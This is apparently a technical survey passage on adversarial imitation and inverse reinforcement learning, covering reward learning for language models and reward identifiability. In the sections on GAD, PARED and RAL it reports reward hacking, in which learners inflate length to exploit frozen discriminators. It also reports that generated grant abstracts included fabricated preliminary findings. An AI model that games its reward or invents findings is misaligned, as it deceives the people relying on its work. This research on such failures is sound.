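A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. In *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained small models of this kind to write like large ones while also rewarding correct answers, a method they call RIL. The small models, or students, were Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and InternVL3 models with 1, 2 and 8 billion. The large models, or teachers, were the largest in the same two families, with 72 and 78 billion parameters.

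Each response can earn two rewards:

- **Similarity:** 1 if the discriminator gives the response a probability above 0.5 of coming from a teacher, and 0 otherwise.
- **Correctness:** 1 if a separate language model with 32 billion parameters, called the judge, decides that the response agrees with a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with its output layer changed to produce a single score. The prompt printed in the paper gives the discriminator only the response, without the question or the image, although the formulas list the question as an input. With that prompt, the discriminator cannot check whether a response answers the question, so the judge has to do that.

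Training has three stages. The student first learns from 4 million example responses by supervised fine-tuning. The discriminator then trains on 16 student and 16 teacher responses to each of 40,000 questions. In the last stage, the student writes four new responses to each question, and the program adds four stored teacher responses. It retrains the discriminator, scores all eight responses and subtracts the average from each score. The student becomes more likely to write responses with a positive result and less likely to write those with a negative one. A penalty limits how far the student moves from the fine-tuned model.

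Suppose all four teacher responses score 2. One student response is correct but recognisable as the student's, one is wrong but written like a teacher's, and the other two are wrong and recognisable. The average score across all eight responses is 1.25.

| Response | Total reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Each teacher response | 2 | +0.75 |
| Correct, in the student's style | 1 | −0.25 |
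| Wrong, in a teacher's style | 1 | −0.25 |
| Each other wrong response | 0 | −1.25 |

The two rewards have equal weight, so a correct answer in the student's own style earns no more reward than a wrong answer in a teacher's style. In this setup, training makes both kinds of answer less likely. Discouraging correct answers because of their style seems like a poor choice when correctness is the goal, but the teacher responses also give the student examples to learn from on questions it can't yet answer.

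The next table gives scores on MathVista, a test of mathematical problems with images. The single teacher is the largest model in the student's family.

| Student | Before training | Judge's reward only | RIL, one teacher | RIL, two teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 1 billion | 45.8 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| InternVL3, 2 billion | 57.0 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 61.2 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 71.7 |
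| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 67.8 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 71.6 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 77.8 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter student outscored both of its teachers, which scored 74.2 and 79.0. It also beat them on ChartQA, a chart-reading test, scoring 95.6 to their 89.5 and 89.7, but the training data included material from ChartQA. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, its score rose from 55.0 to 65.7 but stayed below its teachers' 68.2 and 72.2.

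Lee and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method for the 7-billion student:

| Version | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.7 | 65.7 |
| Discriminator frozen after its first training | 75.3 | 61.2 |
| No discriminator | 69.5 | 57.2 |
| No judge, or fixed rules for checking answers | about 65 | about 54 |
| No penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model | 59.9 | 42.9 |

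Without the judge, the student ended up slightly worse than before training, which supports the claim that the discriminator mainly measures style. Using fixed rules to reward correctness worked no better than not rewarding it at all, perhaps because the rules missed too many correct answers that were worded differently.

The effect of the discriminator is harder to isolate. The scores without it are identical to those for training on the judge's reward alone, which also leaves out the teachers' responses. Part of the 10.2-point gap on MathVista may therefore come from learning directly from those responses. Comparing the frozen and retrained discriminators is fairer, and retraining added 4.4 points. Lee and colleagues give no error bars for any of these scores.

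They also found that the yes-or-no similarity reward worked better than a continuous score, which they attribute to its clearer signal. The cut-off also means that once a response is judged similar to a teacher's, making it more similar adds no reward, so the reward can only increase if the response is correct.

### Adding correction from the teacher's actions

RIL uses a judge to measure success directly. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no task reward, and instead combines a discriminator reward with direct correction. Its method, FA-OPD, trains a teacher model on the demonstrations by flow matching, which generates data by gradually moving random noise towards realistic examples. A smaller student network acts in the environment, and both models keep learning.

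The teacher helps in two ways. First, it acts as the discriminator. It measures how badly a state-action pair fits the expert's data and how badly it fits the student's. The reward is

r = (misfit to student's data − misfit to expert's data) / 0.1

If the misfits are 0.5 and 0.3, the reward is 2 and D is 0.88. The teacher also proposes an action in each state the student visits, and the student receives a penalty of β times the squared difference between its action and the proposal. This resembles DAgger, except that the corrections come from a learned model instead of the expert. The model can be wrong in states unlike those in the demonstrations, where corrections matter most.

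In a simulated task of picking up a block and moving it to a target, FA-OPD succeeded in 99.8% of trials, compared with 83.0% for a cloned diffusion policy and 28.0% for GAIL. Adding the correction sped up learning and improved the final result. The best setting was β = 2. Learning was slower with β = 5 but reached a similar level, while β = 10 was still behind after 7 million steps. The results for β = 5 and β = 10 come from only two training runs each.

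Without a task reward, the student has no direct way to tell a better run from one that is merely unlike the expert's. Wan and colleagues trained students on a simulated walking task with experts of five different abilities:

| Expert's return | Student's return |
|---|---|
| 265 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 4,061 |
| 5,357 | 4,287 |

They report that the student outperformed the expert at the second and third levels, but its average was higher only at the second, by 128 points. The student's results there had a standard deviation of 312.

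## Adversarial rewards for language models

Language models often have to learn tasks that nobody can write a reward function for, such as giving advice or writing a poem. Good examples of these tasks are plentiful, and models are usually trained on them with supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to language models. Several methods published since late 2025 instead train a discriminator on the examples and use its score as a reward.

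### Writing text as a series of actions

The prompt is the starting state. Each token, a word or part of a word, is an action, and the next state is the text so far with that token added. A 400-token response is therefore a run of 400 steps.

Language models avoid the unknown dynamics that make imitation learning difficult for robots. Each action just adds a token to the text, so training needs no simulator, and the model can answer the same prompt as many times as compute allows. Training still needs reinforcement learning, because the discriminator's gradient cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token.

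Users will still ask questions that aren't in the fine-tuning dataset, which typically has one expert response per prompt. Errors can also compound, as they did for the cloned driver. If the model makes a mistake halfway through a calculation, it has to continue from that mistake, but it was fine-tuned only on text the expert wrote.

Most of these methods treat the whole response as a single action and give it one reward. That reward doesn't accumulate over tokens, so its sign no longer favours long or short responses. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so adding 5 to every reward has no effect. Length can still matter if the discriminator has learned that the expert writes longer responses than the learner.

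Ziebart's model of the expert carries over too. In the version that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe, the probability of a response is proportional to

π₀(response | prompt) × e^(reward / β)

where π₀ is a default policy, such as the model before this training, and β sets the cost of departing from it. Turning this into a probability requires a sum over every possible response. No one can compute that sum for text, so practical methods sample responses from the learner, as guided cost learning did for robots.

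### Learning from a teacher that provides only text

Companies that sell access to a language model often provide its text but not the probabilities behind it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) for this case. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

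The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each response a score. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student. As in T-REX, the difference between the two scores determines the probability of picking the correct response, which here is the teacher's, and training raises this probability. The student's reward is the discriminator's score for its response.

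With an ideal discriminator, this score is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability for the response to the student's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. GRPO cancels the constant, so GAD's reward is the same ℓ that AIRL uses, applied to whole responses. It should make the student concentrate on responses the teacher often gives instead of covering every response the teacher might give. Chi and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, while fine-tuning spread the student's probability across all ten.

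Before adversarial training starts, the student spends one epoch (one pass through the data) on supervised fine-tuning, while the discriminator trains on the same prompts. Both warm-ups improved the 7-billion-parameter student's score, which was 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 without the student's warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the method did no better than fine-tuning alone, which scored 49.2. Orsini and Xu had likewise found with simulated robots that a good starting policy is of little use if the reward starts out untrained.

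To get these scores, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' total, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The teacher scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD | Length, fine-tuning | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
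| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD's margins over fine-tuning are small. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a score of 50.6 means the student's answer got about 8.2, and a score of 52.1 means it got about 8.7. The margin was somewhat larger on prompts from three other collections, where the largest student averaged 51.0 with GAD, 49.1 with fine-tuning and 49.5 with neither.

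Part of the gain may come from length, because the GAD students wrote considerably more than the teacher and model judges tend to favour longer answers. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's score to choose which saved version of each student to report, but they limited answer length when choosing, and human evaluators agreed with the ranking. In almost every comparison, the evaluators preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

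### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

Reward models for language models are usually frozen before the policy trains on them. Chi and colleagues tested whether GAD's discriminator could be used this way. They fine-tuned a student for one epoch, froze it, and trained a discriminator for two epochs to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores.

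After about 300 steps, the student was reward hacking. Its responses grew as long as 1,300 tokens and no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, Chi and colleagues saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

A frozen discriminator is trained on responses from only one version of the student. If the teacher's responses were a little more thorough, the discriminator may have learned to score longer responses higher, and its training data contained no extremely long responses to correct this. An updated discriminator is soon trained on such responses, labelled as the student's, and starts to score them lower for excessive length. The correction was incomplete, since the final GAD students still wrote 13–33% more than the teacher.

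Updating the discriminator can make it forget failures it had learned to penalise. Suppose a student sometimes invents facts and sometimes refuses to answer. If one update makes it refuse more often, the next batch contains few invented facts, and the discriminator gradually stops penalising them. To counter this, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) takes half of each discriminator batch from a store of the student's recent responses, each kept with its prompt and the teacher's response. The student still learns only from fresh responses.

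Old responses also make the reward less sensitive to any one version of the student. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal score for A is then 2.77 higher than for B. If half the batch is stored responses, split evenly between A and B, the gap falls to 2.01.

Ma and colleagues retrained GAD for comparison and had three models judge the results. The scores are averages over four sets of prompts, and a score of 50 again means parity with a reference answer.

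| Student | Judge | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with past responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
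| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Using past responses raised scores by 1 to 2 points in every row, with the same amount of discriminator training. In four of the six rows, this gain was at least as large as GAD's gain over fine-tuning. The judges scored the same responses, but one put GAD's advantage for the Qwen student at 0.1 points and another at 1.9, so a difference of about a point depends heavily on the judge.

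The theory supports using past responses less strongly than the experiments do. Ma and colleagues prove that old responses make the reward more accurate if they reduce its random error by more than they bias it, but that condition is what needs to be shown.

### A reward simple enough to read

GAD's discriminator has billions of parameters, so it is hard to see why it scores one response higher than another. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, which restricts the discriminator to eight features of a response. These are helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another language model, five numbers that describe the topic, and the response's length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products, and the reward is log D.

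The discriminator can do no better than chance once the expert and the learner have the same average for each of these quantities. This is close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Anyone can read the weights, but, as with feature matching, the learner won't pick up anything that the features leave out.

That made it possible to see how a frozen reward fails. The expert was GPT-5.1, which wrote separate responses for adults and children, and each audience had its own discriminator. In the children's discriminator, length had a weight of 3.75 and squared length a weight of 0.88, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. If we ignore products of features, lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminator's odds that the expert wrote it by nearly 8.

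A learner trained on the frozen reward did lengthen its responses by that much on average. By the end, a randomly chosen expert response outscored a randomly chosen learner response only 7.6% of the time, so the learner usually scored higher than the expert it was supposed to copy. When the reward was updated regularly, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations, and the expert response scored higher in 54% of comparisons.

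The next table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each trained model to the original, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Ties don't count.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED with a frozen reward | 58.1% | – |
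| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then the two ratings as the reward | 73.8% | – |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the expert's response to its own, without a separate reward. With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED did worse than fine-tuning when used instead of it, but using PARED after fine-tuning did better than fine-tuning alone. With 500, PARED also did better when used instead of fine-tuning.

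Removing length from the features worked about as well as updating the reward. Without the length feature, PARED reached 84.6% from the original model, with no fine-tuning, and 83.2% with a frozen reward. Updating the discriminator seems to matter most when the designer has included a feature the learner can exploit.

The gains also may not come from closer imitation. In the runs that began with fine-tuning, which include the best result, the learner's features moved further from the demonstrations during PARED training. With a different model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%, but using the two ratings as the reward raised it to 75.9%. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from a language model, so the results don't show how well the method imitates people.

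DR-IRL, presented at ICLR in 2026, divides the reward by type of harm instead of by audience. It learns a separate safety reward from demonstrations for each category, so that common harms don't crowd out rare ones.

### Learning to reason from answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. They usually learn to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Some methods add a discriminator to this checker. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does so because a correct answer can still be badly written. But essays and financial analysis have no such checker.

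Supervised fine-tuning is a poor substitute when the demonstrations contain only answers, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that might lead to it, and that sum has too many terms to compute. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) avoids the sum with an adversarial method called RARO.

RARO uses one language model as both answerer and critic. The answerer reasons about a question and gives an answer. The critic receives the question, the expert's answer and the answerer's, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

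| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Answerer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Calls a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the answerer's answer | 0 | 1 |

For the mathematical tasks, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the answerer 0.6. If the critic has a 70% chance of identifying the expert's answer, its expected reward for picking is 0.7, so it should pick. Below 55%, it should call a tie. Without that option, an answerer that matched the expert perfectly would get 0 or 1 at random, which averages 0.5 and provides no useful training signal. A tie gives it a steady 0.6.

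Cai and colleagues compared RARO with supervised fine-tuning and with a reward based on the model's own probabilities. Under that reward, the model writes some reasoning and earns more if the reasoning makes the expert's answer more probable. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert poems came from the Poetry Foundation, and the figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

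| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | Own probability | RARO | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 2.2% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 25.0% | – |

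RARO beat the best method without a checker by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath with the largest model and 19.1 on poetry. These margins are much larger than GAD's, and the mathematical ones don't depend on grading by a model. RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that training on checked answers gave on Countdown, but only 55–60% on DeepMath. Checking a Countdown answer takes one line of arithmetic, whereas judging a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem.

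The reward based on the model's own probability hardly helped on Countdown or poetry. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities are too uninformative. Another likely reason is that only the expert's exact words earn this reward. A puzzle can have several solutions, and even good reasoning doesn't make one particular poem probable. A critic, by contrast, can give a high reward to any answer that looks like an expert's.

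Removing any part of RARO lowered the smallest model's score on DeepMath. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

| Version | Accuracy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% | |
| No ties | 38.6% | |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% | The reward became erratic |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always called a tie |
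| No store of past answers | 35.4% | The answerer cycled through old tricks |

Without past answers, the rewards began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic called a tie every time. This is the forgetting that Ma later addressed in GAD. Even with the full method, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70%. The answerer cannot have been right nearly that often, so many wrong answers probably also earned a reward of 0.6.

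The DeepMath test is also easier than a task with no checker, because each demonstration is the correct final answer, which is all a checker needs. When the policy's answer matches the demonstration, the critic can return a tie without using any mathematics. The critic has no such shortcut on poetry, where the rewards oscillated during training.

Each RARO step took 15–32% longer than a step of training on checked answers, and RARO needed more steps. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with RARO required 32 H100 processors, compared with 8 for fine-tuning. The critic remains useful after training. When the critic chose among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament, the largest model's accuracy rose to 68.4%.

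### A score for each step of reasoning

When the demonstrations do include reasoning, a discriminator can judge the steps as well as the answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents Reasoning AIRL, which trains a discriminator to give a probability D at each token and converts it into a reward with AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D).

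A discriminator trained to tell the expert's reasoning from the learner's could rely on writing style, so Fanconi and colleagues change the labels. They label the learner's reasoning as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert, and label copies of the expert's reasoning as bad if they have inserted an error. Both classes then contain both styles. However, comparing final answers is itself a simple check, so the method needs tasks where two answers can be matched.

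They tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token and only the last token. Scoring only the last token usually worked best, and with that method Reasoning AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The gains were large only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where all three models beat fine-tuning by about 14 to 16 points. The other four gains were under 2 points and within the margin of error. One model did clearly worse than fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.

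Scoring every token made training unstable. One model trained this way scored 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the last token. A wrong judgement about any token adds noise to the reward. Some of the token-level detail was also lost, because the training algorithm averaged the scores and applied the result to the whole response.

The detailed scores were better at locating errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operation in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. For the best model, the drop was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The paper's headline figure of 86.1% counts drops within seven tokens, for which chance gives about 56%. Since the discriminator had trained on solutions with deliberate errors, natural mistakes may be harder to find.

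### Judging an answer without seeing the expert's

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the most recent of these methods and one of the simplest. It trains a separate language model as the judge, which reads a prompt and one answer but not the reasoning. The reward is D, the judge's probability that the answer came from the expert. The judge skips an update whenever its recent accuracy is too high, which keeps it from getting too far ahead of the learner.

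They tested it on three tasks that have a checker, using the checker only to measure the results.

| Task | Checked answers | Fine-tuning | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| Countdown, answered in code | 85.8% | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Working out a molecule's formula | 67.9% | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

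RAL matched training on checked answers on the first two tasks and did better on the third. One reason may be that a checker gives every wrong answer the same 0, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from when all the answers to a prompt are wrong. The judge gave higher scores to answers that were closer to correct, so the learner could still improve. Judge size mattered a great deal, and the larger judges had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Chi and colleagues had found that a larger discriminator slightly hurt GAD, but telling a right answer from a wrong one may take more ability than recognising a style.

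This comparison favours RAL because Bou and colleagues trained it for longer than the other methods and reported the best score each method reached on the test questions during training. How well fine-tuning works depends mainly on whether the task needs reasoning. Fine-tuning on answers alone teaches a model almost nothing about long multiplication, but it easily beat every other method on the chemistry task.

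Two further experiments had no checker. In one, the learner wrote abstracts of research papers. The expert's abstracts were all biomedical, but the prompt didn't say so. With RAL, the learner discovered the subject and wrote on a variety of topics within it. When a frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the judge, 125 of the learner's last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. Haiku had been told the subject and could see a real abstract for comparison. Besides being frozen, it differed from RAL's judge in that it had no training on the task and could only pick a winner.

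In the last experiment, the learner received the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and wrote an abstract for it. The learner had 32 billion parameters and its judge had 235 billion. Evaluators then saw a real abstract and a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. Five language models chose wrongly 35% of the time for RAL and at most 4% of the time for the alternatives. Biomedical researchers chose wrongly 55% of the time for RAL, compared with 44% for the learner before training and 37% for the best commercial model. Guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about 9 points, so the researchers' choices are weaker evidence of improvement than the language models' choices.

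The abstracts also became more convincing by including fabricated preliminary findings, which would be unacceptable from a real applicant. Successful proposals often describe such findings, but the learner was given only a title, so it had no real ones to include.

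## What expert behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

An expert's behaviour may not show the reason for it. Successful applicants, for example, describe preliminary findings because they have some, but that reason does not appear in their proposals. Two obstacles make it hard to infer the reward from behaviour. First, many different rewards fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited recordings. Second, every method assumes some link between an expert's reward and the expert's actions, and that assumption may be wrong. Someone who only wants to copy the behaviour can largely ignore both obstacles, but they matter to anyone who wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve or to use the reward somewhere new.

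### The exact ambiguity

Suppose the expert maximises return plus α times entropy, as in the model behind AIRL. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit such an expert. Choose any number V(s) for each state. The reward

r(s, a) = α × log π_expert(a | s) + V(s) − γ × E[V(s′)]

then explains the expert perfectly, where E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that can follow. No other reward on states and actions fits. The chosen V turns out to be the value of each state under that reward, entropy bonus included. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with −V as the potential.

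Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values V, one for each state.

For example, take two rooms, A and B, each with the same two buttons. Button 1 leads to A and button 2 leads to B, from either room. The expert presses button 2 80% of the time in both rooms. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, two choices of V give these rewards:

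| Room and button | V = 0 in both rooms | V(A) = 16.09, V(B) = 17.63 |
|---|---|---|
| A, button 1 | −1.61 | 0 |
| A, button 2 | −0.22 | 0 |
| B, button 1 | −1.61 | 1.54 |
| B, button 2 | −0.22 | 1.54 |

In the first column the expert likes pressing button 2, and in the second it likes being in room B. Both rewards produce the same 80/20 behaviour. If someone swaps the wires so that button 1 leads to B, a learner trained on the first reward still presses button 2 and spends most of its time in A, while a learner trained on the second presses button 1 and spends most of its time in B.

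### Watching the expert somewhere else

Recording the expert again after the swap would show whether the expert likes room B or button 2, because only an expert who likes room B would change buttons. Cao and colleagues proved a theorem about two experts who share a reward but act in environments with different dynamics or discount factors. The experts' policies together determine the reward up to an added constant if no non-constant shaping term has the same effect on the reward in both environments.

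Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an equivalent condition that a computer can check. For each action a and each environment i, form the matrix I − γ_i T_a, where T_a holds that environment's transition probabilities. Put the two environments side by side and stack the actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the result has rank

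2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. In the two-room example the matrix has four columns and rank 3, so one swap of the wires is enough. Rolland and colleagues also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 squares from two experts whose moves went astray with different probabilities (0.4 and 0.2).

The environments can even be the same if one expert is more patient than the other, provided the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1. This is also the condition under which a single expert reveals a reward that depends only on the state, the restriction AIRL uses. The two rooms meet this condition, but the chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square does not, so watching a patient and an impatient player there would not reveal the bonus for white squares.

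A deadline can also help an observer tell rewards apart, as a second environment can. On the last press before time runs out, an expert who likes room B has no reason to prefer either button, while an expert who likes button 2 still presses it 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues proved that a reward that stays the same over time can be recovered up to a constant from the expert's changing policy in one environment. The observer must know the reward for the final state. The expert must also be able to be in any state at the final decision, and the available action sequences must produce as many independent patterns of visits as there are states.

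Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many experts we watch. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment containing a variable that the expert's actions don't affect, such as the weather or a stock market. A farmer may love sunny days but can't cause them, so that preference never affects the farmer's decisions.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues showed that if observing a third expert would not narrow down the reward any further, then every reward that fits the first two experts' behaviour gives an optimal policy in the third expert's environment. In a grid where wind blew the agent off course, observing four experts under different wind patterns revealed all that could be learned about the reward. The recovered reward was wrong in places, but it still produced the right policy under a new wind pattern.

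Knowing what the reward can depend on also helps identify it. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 that the condition required. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the behaviour of two experts determined it exactly, with no unknown constant left over.

### Preferring a reward that rarely changes

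When the reward can change over time, the ambiguity is larger, because V can take different values at every time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, resolve it by looking for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last time step, extending the current stretch of time steps for as long as one fixed reward can explain the expert's policy, and starting a new stretch when none can. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

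The algorithm is guaranteed to find a history with the fewest goal changes that can explain the expert's behaviour. If the expert's goals actually changed more often than that, the algorithm returns the wrong history. Shehab and colleagues also search for rewards built from as few features as possible, but they solve an easier, approximate version of that problem.

### When the recordings are finite

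The rank condition assumes exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the condition can be badly misleading when those probabilities are not known exactly. Their example uses two environments, each with a good state, worth 1, and a bad state, worth 0. In the first, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β.

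The experts have almost no influence in these environments, so they act almost at random whatever their reward. The reversed reward, the negative of the true one, therefore fits both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. Yet the rank condition holds for any β above zero. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, an expert with α = 1 would leave it 34% of the time, purely because of the entropy bonus. A learner trained on the reversed reward would leave it 64% of the time.

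Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The shaping terms that go unnoticed in an environment form a flat space, like a plane through the origin. The spaces for two environments always share one direction, the constant. The second principal angle, θ, measures how far apart they are otherwise, and is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. If each expert comes within ε of the best possible result under the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward in any environment falls short under the true reward by at most

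ε / (C × sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. A single expert also gives a guarantee, but only for environments close to the original.

The bound is much too loose to use as a forecast. With two actions, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and rewards no larger than 1, two of the factors in 1/C multiply to about two trillion. In a windy grid, though, the effect was in the expected direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recorded one expert with wind blowing north and another with wind blowing east. Stronger winds increased the angle and gave rewards that transferred better.

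### Choosing where to watch

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses these ideas to decide where to record the expert next. An environment is informative about a part of the reward if changing that part would change what the expert does there. The algorithm first records the expert in each available environment. It then repeatedly fits a reward, estimates which environment would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain, and records the expert there.

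The guarantee applies to a finite list of environments, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model with a known α. The warm-up must be long enough to give a reliable first estimate but take up no more than half of the rounds. Under these conditions, the learner's worst shortfall across the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recordings, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the list, there may be a further error from parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal, and more recordings cannot reduce this error.

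The next table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 recordings. Training used ten random environments that differed from each other either evenly or unevenly.

| Where the expert was recorded | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
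| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| One environment, behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Observing the expert in several environments helped most when the environments differed from one another by similar amounts. Choosing which environments to use helped mainly when some were much more unusual than others. With only one environment, using the inferred reward gave worse results than cloning the expert's policy, so inferring a reward does not in itself help when the recordings leave the reward this ambiguous.

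The version without a warm-up did best, although the theorem does not cover it. It also produced the earlier maze result, in which 20 recordings were enough. The version with a warm-up needed about 60 to do as well. Both versions could choose mazes with no route to any goal, and the one without a warm-up often did. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

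### Three models of the expert

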